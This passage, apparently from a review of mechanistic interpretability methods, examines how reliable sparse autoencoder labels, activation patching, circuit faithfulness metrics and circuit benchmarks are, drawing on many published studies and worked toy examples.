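This test was also stricter than the one the labels were meant to pass. It counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues said that a high-scoring label explains a neuron's strongest activations. It also gave rare words as much weight as common ones. Even so, people who read "days of the week" will expect the neuron to respond to Thursday. Huang and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations to see whether the model's answers changed as the labels implied, and found little or no effect.

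Labelling methods have improved since then. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a typical procedure now samples texts from across a latent's whole range of activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a particularly careful version. The labelling model is given up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range, and a different model then tests the label on separate articles. The test includes texts that activate a similar latent but not the labelled one, which should catch labels that are too broad, a fault that Bills and colleagues had noticed in their own labels. The study labels 100 latents chosen for their large effect on the model and another 100 chosen at random, so the two groups can be compared.

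Studies still define a good label differently. *SAEExplainer* (2026) measures the gap between a latent's average activation on strongly and weakly activating samples. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which examines a network that predicts protein structure, calculates precision and recall for single latents, but counts a latent as active only when it reaches 60 per cent of its maximum. That rule would remove most of the 5,520 awkward snippets in the invented example and make "film music" look like an excellent name. The study also reports a correlation that includes the weak activations, which is a good way to check how much the threshold matters.

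Language models may now be better than people at describing features. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), an automated procedure did better than human users at describing latents of image SAEs and predicting their activations, but the direct comparison covers only two latents. The same study found most of the latents "rather opaque", even though the SAEs rebuilt the original data well.

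Even with better labellers, *DECODE* (2026) points out, no latent comes with a correct label to compare against, so a low score could mean that the labelling model did badly or that the latent has no coherent meaning. High scores can be misleading too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some SAEs on randomly chosen activations and others on activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The second group got higher label scores in 79 per cent of comparisons but was generally worse at rebuilding the activations, so a researcher who chose between SAEs by label score would often pick the less accurate one.

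### Two runs, two dictionaries

If SAEs find the features that a network really uses, two SAEs trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed, the value that determines the random numbers training starts from. Even the order of the data was the same. They paired each latent in one SAE with its best counterpart in the other. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45 degrees).

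SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42 per cent of their latents on a small model, Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent on Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had 131,000 latents. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had excellent labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87, but its nearest counterpart in another run was unrelated. Whether an SAE finds an interpretable latent can therefore depend on the seed.

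How much SAEs disagree depends on their type. Older SAEs with a penalty on total activation agree much better, and earlier studies found that small ones shared more than 90 per cent of their latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 SAEs of a newer type, trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 per cent of the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. With much more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent. An older type had almost no unstable latents, but it rebuilt the activations less accurately.

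The unstable latents mattered less to the network. Removing them did little harm, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. They were also more often about spelling and punctuation. Yet in every run they occupied nearly the same region of the activation space, so they weren't simply noise. The runs could be dividing that region differently, as two surveyors might divide the same field with different sets of lines. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Their SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

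Training SAEs on more data helps, although the usual scores can be good even when much is missing. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its latents closely matched the reference's, compared with 29 per cent for an SAE trained on 50 million.

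Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units can't be broken down further. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. To test whether latents break down further, they trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. A latent for Einstein split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. So a large dictionary contains combinations, like the invented entry for praised music, as well as basic features. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and should depend on the task. These results undermine any claim that "Einstein"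 is one of the network's basic concepts, though they don't make the Einstein latent false.

### A latent that skips "short"

Someone who reads only a latent's top examples, however many, will also miss the cases where it fails to activate. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. One of them, in an SAE on Gemma-2-2B, activates on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the model knows how "short" is spelled. Another latent, which responds to the word "short" in its various forms, activates instead.

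Chanin and colleagues showed that this second latent also carries information about the first letter. Its direction has only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component as the main latent's, but the second latent activates about five times as strongly, so its contribution is similar. Switching it off made the model worse at naming the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off had little effect.

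They call this *feature absorption*, and SAE training encourages it. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions of length 1. Both features are present whenever the word is "short". An SAE with one latent for each needs a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2 to rebuild the activation. If the "short" latent points along the diagonal between them, it can rebuild the activation equally well on its own with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. Training penalises total strength, so it favours the second solution, and the "starts with S" latent ends up inactive on "short".

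Every example that activates the main latent may still begin with S, so its name looks perfect. To find the words it misses, a researcher has to start from a list of words that begin with S and check which ones fail to activate it. Anyone can make such a list for spelling, but the same check would be much harder for a latent labelled "deception", because nobody has a complete list of cases. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and consider their measurements an underestimate.

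### What agreement between runs is worth

SAEs trained with different seeds can match because they contain the same error, as the Greenwich schoolboys' drawings did. Feature absorption is probably an error of this kind, because it lowers the loss whatever the seed.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that a latent has a 90 per cent chance of reappearing in a second run if it is one of the network's own features, and a 60 per cent chance if it is only a by-product of the method. Finding it again multiplies the odds that it is real by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, while failing to find it multiplies them by 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25.

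This holds only if real features nearly always reappear. An SAE whose dictionary is too small for all the features will omit some, and which ones it omits may depend on the seed. Care is also needed because, as with the surveyors' field, a latent's failure to reappear is evidence against that latent, not against the region it came from.

Agreement between seeds is still better evidence than a good label. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable latents almost disappeared, but many label scores stayed high. Neither the text nor the SAE method alone can therefore explain all the agreement on the trained model. Many of the same latents recur across seeds because of something the model learned.

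### How many cases the method explains

A reader of published examples also needs to know how many attempts failed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) are unusually open about this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another between a particular prompt and the model's answer. They report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They describe the published cases as successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

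Few other studies give a comparable figure, and those that do count different things:

| Study | Attempts | Successes | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues (2023) | 307,200 neurons | Over 1,000 (about 0.3%) | A label score of at least 0.8 |
| Lindsey and colleagues (2025) | Prompts tried, number not given | About a quarter | The researchers found the insight satisfying |
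| Lindsey and colleagues (2025) | Poems investigated, number not given | About half | Features for a planned rhyme word |
| Patel and colleagues (2026) | 100 prompts of one type | 97 | A group of features for the expected middle step |

The last row comes from Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had a language model group the features in each graph, which people had done by hand. The prompts were questions about capitals that take two steps to answer, such as from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The rise from a quarter to 97 per cent does not measure progress, because Patel and colleagues chose a task where the answer was already known to pass through a middle step and checked whether the grouping recovered it, whereas Lindsey and colleagues tried many kinds of prompt without knowing what they would find.

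One figure from less convenient examples is harder to interpret. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) covers 57 language model failures on standard tests of instruction-following, programming and mathematics. Of these, 23 fell into the category that received a detailed graph analysis. This is the number of failures that qualified for the analysis, not the number the graphs explained. The structure of the graphs did not sort the failures into clear types.

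A low success rate also makes the published successes less reliable. Suppose a method works on 20 of 100 prompts, and on the other 80 it produces a convincing but wrong account one time in 16. The researchers will have 25 convincing accounts, five of them wrong. If the method worked on 90 prompts, the same rate of false alarms would give fewer than one wrong account among about 90. Follow-up experiments can weed out some of the wrong accounts, and Lindsey and colleagues ran such experiments for their case studies.

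Readers can't make this correction if a paper doesn't report its failures. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations that describe how an input would have to change to alter a model's decision. It finds that selected explanations can be impossible to tell from ordinary variation, even with good access to the process, and recommends setting rules before generating any explanations. The same reasoning applies to latents and graphs, and automation makes it easier to publish a random sample. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text, but then used a language model to flag the interesting ones for people to read. This is a sensible way to look for discoveries, but it still selects examples, just as a person would.

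### In defence of striking examples

Lindsey and colleagues defend their case studies as existence proofs, since one well-tested example is enough to show that a model can do something. In one case, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before Claude began the second line of a rhyming couplet, though they had expected it to improvise until the line's last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features could make the model end the line with "habit". If they read the case correctly, it shows that the model sometimes plans ahead, no matter how many other poems they discarded.

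They also compare their work to early microscopy, when biologists had to describe what they saw before they could form good theories. Geirhos and colleagues, who are critical of feature visualisation, also recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis. Choosing striking examples does no harm at the exploratory stage, because a hypothesis can come from anywhere.

The same examples are weak evidence for a general claim. One good case can show that a latent responds to film music, but calling it "the film-music latent" requires a sample of everything that activates it and a list of film-music texts that should. To claim that Claude usually plans its rhymes, researchers would need poems that nobody had chosen for the result. Lindsey and colleagues come closer to this by reporting that they found planning features in about half the poems they examined, but they can't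 say whether the model improvised the other half or their tool missed the features.

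## Circuits tested by intervention and by second analysis

When Wood removed the prism at Nancy, the observers' reports stayed the same, so the prism could not have been producing what they saw. Researchers do something similar to a neural network when they patch an activation or disable a component. This seems to avoid most of the errors in the historical cases, because a computer records the output, so nobody has to judge whether a spark has brightened, and changing a component that merely correlates with a behaviour should make no difference. The researcher still has to choose what to change and what to put in its place, and then interpret the result.

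### A patch that opens an unused path

If features are directions, researchers will often want to patch a network's activation along one direction and leave the rest alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong. Their smallest example is a network with three units that takes in a number *x*:

h₁ = *x*, h₂ = 0, h₃ = *x*

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

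The output always equals *x*, and the signal travels through h₃. Unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. Unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never changes.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5. Replacing h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Replacing h₁ alone or h₂ alone leaves it at 1. But the researcher could also patch along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂. On the plane of these two units, the input 1 is the point (1, 0) and the input 5 is the point (5, 0). Each point splits into a part along the diagonal and a part at right angles to it:

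(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, −0.5)

(5, 0) = (2.5, 2.5) + (2.5, −2.5)

The patch takes the diagonal part from the run on 5 and keeps the other part from the run on 1:

(2.5, 2.5) + (0.5, −0.5) = (3, 2)

Unit h₂ now has the value 2, which no input ever gives it, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has carried the difference in h₁ over to h₂, which the network never does by itself. Because the patch works as well as replacing h₃, the diagonal can be mistaken for the place where the network stores *x*.

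Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped a circuit for this task. Part of the circuit transmits information about whether the repeated name came first or second, and Makelov and colleagues searched automatically for a direction that carries this information. They searched in the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and in a block of 3,072 units in layer 8, which seemed to contribute very little to the task.

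| What they patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer-8 block | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

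(Above 100 per cent, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

Patching one direction in the block had a far larger effect than patching the whole block, and removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The block has 3,072 dimensions but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning they have no influence on its output. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which could not contain anything learned about names.

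### The reply from the method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method, and Geiger had helped write parts of the paper they were answering.

Wu and colleagues' main argument uses the three-unit network, whose output depends on 2h₂ + h₃. The h₃ direction doesn't line up exactly with that combination, so part of it is disconnected too. When they remove that part and patch along what remains, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The direction that everyone agrees is correct therefore seems to fail the test.

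This result depends on a detail of the calculation. Removing part of a direction makes it shorter, and Wu and colleagues did not scale it back to length 1. They note that Makelov and colleagues did, and write that this would only strengthen the objection. Working it through gives the opposite answer:

| Direction | Full patch | Disconnected part removed | Removed, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
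| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Diagonal of h₁ and h₂ | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The correct direction does worse than the misleading one without rescaling, and both pass with it. The test can't separate them in either case, because the output is a single number and only one direction affects it. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test doesn't work as a general definition of an illusion. Their objection weakens the GPT-2 result less, because hundreds of directions affect the output there and the two directions scored very differently.

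They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since the patch flipped only 4.2 per cent of answers. They point out that a model which moves from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent confidence has lost half its preference without changing its answer. That is true, but GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7 per cent of that preference (measured in log-odds) lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. Their criticism of a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

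The two teams hardly disagree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on names and flipped about 70 per cent of answers in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the block. They also expect such directions to be common, but regard them as facts about a network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues admit that the block might contain two real signals that normally cancel, as the two units in the film-review network do for music. They think this is unlikely, because nearly every block between two communicating components would need such a pair of signals. They concede that rotating the axes of the three-unit network makes the diagonal the faithful direction. Calling the diagonal an illusion therefore assumes that the model's components are meaningful units.

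Researchers still dispute how much a successful patch proves. It shows that changing the activation along a direction changes the answer, but a researcher needs more evidence to claim that the network uses that direction when nobody is patching it. One easy check is to patch the whole component as well. The result is suspicious if patching the direction alone has a much larger effect.

### What to put in place of the missing parts

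Researchers measure a circuit's faithfulness by ablating, or switching off, everything outside it. The rest of the network still takes input from each ablated part, so they have to supply a value for it. Common choices are zero, the part's average value over many inputs, and its value on a different input.

The film-review network shows how much this matters. Take the praise circuit, which keeps unit A and ablates unit B. The full network gives both of these reviews a score of 1:

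| Value given to unit B | Score for "A wonderful film" | Score for "Wonderful music" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 (100% of the full score) | 2 (200%) |
| 1, its average over the six reviews | 0 (0%) | 1 (100%) |
| 2, its value for "Dull music" | −1 (−100%) | 0 (0%) |

The same circuit can look perfect, useless or worse than useless, depending only on the value used to replace a component outside it.

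Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found differences like these in real circuits. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared used the same procedure. The circuit for Mary and John had originally scored 87 per cent. When Miller and colleagues varied the replacement values, and whether they ablated whole components or only the connections between them, some scores were above 100 per cent and others below zero. Averaging the percentages for the individual sentences also gave a much higher figure than averaging the model's preferences first and then taking a percentage.

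Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence. The middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the calculation divides by the full model's preference, which was close to zero for those sentences. A circuit can score well on average because it overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others.

Not all of this is error, because different ablations test different things. Setting an activation to zero removes everything it carried, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences keeps what those sentences share and removes only the information about which name it should be. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In tiny networks with known circuits, three automatic search methods had seemed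 to fail, but all three succeeded once Miller and colleagues judged them by the kind of ablation the methods had used. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other inputs still led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

### Six circuits and three strict tests

A high score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. The equivalence test requires the circuit to outscore the full model on about half of the examples. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test looks for connections in the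 circuit that matter no more than ones added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built in by hand | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming variables in program documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits come from GPT-2 Small, and the two above them from much smaller networks. The circuit for choosing a later year completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its connections, and about a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit, without making either circuit less faithful.

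These failures are less serious than they sound, because the equivalence test depends only on whether the circuit or the full model scores higher on each example, not by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every example fails, while one that scores far above it on half the examples and far below it on the rest passes. The published circuits also did well against random ones, and both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. So the researchers had found parts that matter for the task, along with some that don't, but had not isolated a self-contained mechanism.

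### The same search on different examples

The tests above take a finished circuit and check it. Another approach is to repeat the search and see whether the same circuit comes back. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for three language tasks on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama with about a billion weights. They drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, with some examples repeated and others left out, and ran an automatic search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

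overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

The average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14 at that level of overlap. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80. The larger models gave less stable circuits than GPT-2.

Part of the variation comes from the network. Researchers usually estimate the effect of each connection with a fast approximation, but in GPT-2, Méloux and colleagues also calculated it exactly. The exact effect still varied from one input to the next by about half its average size, while the approximate effect often varied by more than its average. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring connections can produce a different circuit when these values change slightly.

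Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. On the task of choosing a later year, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave a circuit with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections. Both disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the examples, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one over the other.

For the other two tasks, the outputs of circuits from the same Llama model differed from the model's own on about 70 per cent of the examples or more. A search that fails to find a working circuit is likely to return a different failure each time, so this variation is weak evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable. Méloux and colleagues suggest treating a circuit as stable if its average overlap across at least 100 redrawn datasets is above 0.8. They call this threshold tentative, but publishing the overlap would be useful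 whatever the threshold.

Some variation may occur because one "task" is really several. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for variants of one task can overlap little and work poorly on one another's examples. It proposes grouping the examples by how the model processes them, then looking for a circuit in each group. *Certified Circuits* (2026) treats the same instability as a fault in the search and proposes a method with guarantees against it. The two explanations could each be right for different circuits.

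High overlap can also mislead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that when researchers describe circuits as sets of whole components, they get much the same set across examples of a task. Disabling that set also does more harm than disabling a random set of the same size. But circuits for unrelated tasks consist largely of the same components, so someone who studied only one task could easily mistake general-purpose components for the mechanism behind that task.

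### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

People who study almost the same network can also disagree about its algorithm. The best-known case involves group multiplication. In mathematics, a group is a set of things that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. Researchers train a small network to take two shuffles and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

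Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks convert each shuffle into a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiply the two matrices and find the shuffle that matches the product. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded that the network combines partial facts about the shuffles. For example, if one shuffle moves the first card to third place and the next moves the third card to fifth, together they move the first card to fifth. Only 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move the first card to fifth place, and a few more facts of this kind leave only one possible shuffle.

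In one network trained on shuffles of five cards, Chughtai and colleagues removed the components that matched their matrices, and the loss, a measure of error, rose from about 0.0000001 to 20.9. Guessing evenly among the 120 shuffles would give 4.8, so those components mattered, but this doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices. A shuffle can be written as a matrix whose 1s mark where each card moves, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the result of doing one shuffle after the other. Activations that track partial facts about a shuffle will therefore resemble parts of the matrices, and removing them will raise the loss whether or not the network multiplies matrices.

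The matrices accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the outputs of networks trained on clock arithmetic, but only 59 per cent in the network trained on shuffles, which left more room for another explanation.

In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues described structure that both teams had missed and that brought the two accounts closer together. They also tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Anyone can measure the accuracy by trying all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of shuffles, but a correct explanation should allow a shorter proof because it shows which calculations can be skipped. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained on shuffles, while the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. For the other networks, their explanation is either incomplete or too loose to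 support such a proof.

### Eighty-five circuits for one function

More data or better experiments might settle a dispute like this one. But sometimes several explanations pass every test researchers have agreed to use, so no single explanation is identifiable by those tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit.

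One network had two layers of three units between its inputs and its output. It had learned XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate XOR from simpler steps, for example:

(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)

(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 interpretations of its activations as logical steps, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network so that every intervention had the predicted effect.

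As the networks' layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, presumably because it left fewer units unused.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the practical problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, so the evidence can't rule out much, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only in whether they include an unneeded unit. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

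*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect the same in large models, with a proof that several circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to one task. The argument is partly about counting. Twenty connections, far fewer than a real model has, have 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million. Suppose each subset contributes a total between −10 and 10 to the answer, and differences smaller than 0.01 don't matter. Then there are only 2,000 distinguishable totals, so on average more than 500 subsets share each one.

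### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction is a method for matching the steps of an algorithm to a network's activations. The researcher proposes an algorithm and specifies which activations represent which of its variables. If changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching activations always lead to the same output, the algorithm counts as a description of the network. This test is stricter than comparing outputs alone because the intermediate steps must also match.

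How strict the test is depends on the map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, an arbitrarily complicated map can match any network to any algorithm. Suppose a network with random weights gives every input a different set of activations. A complicated enough map can work out the input from the activations, run the whole algorithm itself, and then set new activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output. The match is then perfect even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

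The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, which pick out directions and can't do much calculation. But like sparse autoencoders, this remedy depends on the assumption that networks store their variables as directions. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow. Using a linear map also doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation, since the diagonal in the three-unit network was a linear direction.

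### Whether there has to be one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. One is *underspecification*, where the evidence is too limited to choose between them, as with the two film reviews that produce the same values of A and B. For this problem, the paper recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by limiting how complex a probe can be.

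In *overdetermination*, the network itself has several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose two units both detect praise and the score uses whichever is larger. Disabling either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. Someone who tests circuits will find two that work, and both are real. Here the remedy is to intervene in more ways, such as disabling both units together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that several circuits write the answer at the same time in a version of Llama with 7 billion weights. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, alternative circuits are more common when a model has low confidence in its answer.

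Even with both remedies, more than one explanation may survive. A realist holds that a network runs one particular algorithm and that an explanation is right only if it describes that algorithm. A realist would therefore conclude that criteria allowing 45,500 interpretations of one tiny network are too weak. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving out any component.

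A pragmatist asks only whether an explanation helps people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but give identical predictions, and few of them worry about this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatist view. Wu and colleagues in effect take it too when they defend a direction because patching it changes the answer.

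The pragmatic answer is more convincing when the rival explanations make the same predictions everywhere, as the two formulations of mechanics do. Two circuits that match a model on a few hundred test sentences may predict different behaviour on the next one. Even a pragmatist then has to choose between them to predict how the model will act in a new situation. Researchers can often look for an input on which the circuits' predictions differ and run the model on it.

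## Tests with known answers and blinded investigators

When several circuits fit a network equally well, researchers can look up the right one only if they built the network themselves or hid something in it. The *Revue scientifique* offered Blondlot the same kind of test with the sealed boxes, in which somebody else knows the answer and the investigator has to find it.

### Circuits built to order

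Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Because the weights come from the program, users know which component carries out each step. But *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that Tracr's networks are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition. A search method might find the circuit in such a network just by ignoring the zeros.

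Gupta and colleagues therefore chose circuits themselves and trained 86 small transformers to carry them out. They assigned each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, they patched that component, made the matching change in the program, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. Components with no assigned step could still influence the output, so they patched those too and penalised any change in the output, which taught the network not to rely on them.

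These networks have more realistic weights than Tracr's, but each does one small task and has too few features to need superposition. Even the built-in circuit is slightly uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only components in the circuit affected the output, but when they set activations to zero, some other components did too. Either the circuits are not entirely right or, as many researchers believe, zeroing is unreliable.

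Knowing the answer helped to distinguish between methods. On 16 of the networks, a search that tests connections by intervening on them beat one that learns which components it can switch off (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. But the way the networks were trained may partly explain this result. The second method uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, and Gupta and colleagues found that their training had left the gradients very small.

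Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tried a wider range of searches on one network with a built-in circuit and on several ordinary language models. For the built-in circuit, the score is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so there they measured faithfulness:

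faithfulness = (circuit's preference − preference with everything ablated) ÷ (full model's preference − preference with everything ablated)

"Preference" is how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one. They calculated this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the connections to all of them, and averaged the distance from 1. These are some of their results for the sentences about Mary and John:

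| Search method | Built-in circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Fast approximation of patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Slower, more accurate approximation | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Comparing activations without patching | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

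Patching every connection gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2, yet it ranked the connections of the built-in circuit worse than random scores did. Mueller and colleagues mention that they ran this method on fewer examples because it is so slow, and that it can miss joint effects because it tests connections one at a time. The method without patching did fairly well on the built-in circuit but hardly better than chance on Qwen-2.5.

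Gupta and colleagues regard networks like theirs as a minimum standard, since a method that fails on such a simple network should also fail on a large model. The second row of the table seems to conflict with this rule. The rule may be wrong, or the faithful circuits in GPT-2 may not be the ones the model uses, which is possible when many circuits fit. The comparison includes only one built-in circuit, so the result could also be peculiar to that network.

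### Latents against single neurons

The benchmark's other half compares ways of dividing up an activation, including sparse autoencoders. For example, a model answering a multiple-choice question might first work out that the correct answer is third on the list, and then fetch the letter in that position. To test this, researchers look for the part of the activation that holds the position. They replace it with the same part from a question whose correct answer is first, and check whether the model now gives the letter of the first option. The score is the percentage of trials in which the model's output matches the prediction.

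A training procedure chose which neurons or latents to patch, using the same method for both. Another approach, distributed alignment search, fits new directions to the proposed algorithm, which gives it an advantage. The table shows the score at each method's best layer:

| What they patched | Position of the answer (Gemma-2) | Country of a city (Gemma-2) | Carrying the one in addition (Llama-3.1) |
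|---|---|---|---|
| Directions fitted to the algorithm | 88 | 67 | 65 |
| Selected neurons | 80 | 65 | 58 |
| Selected SAE latents | 70 | 56 | 55 |
| The whole activation | 74 | 57 | 45 |

In all three columns the latents did worse than ordinary neurons, which SAEs are supposed to improve on. Averaged over all layers, the latents did as well as the whole activation or better, so they do isolate something. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose, and they cite AxBench, a benchmark for steering models, where SAEs also did poorly compared with simple methods. Their test used publicly available SAEs, so better ones remain possible.

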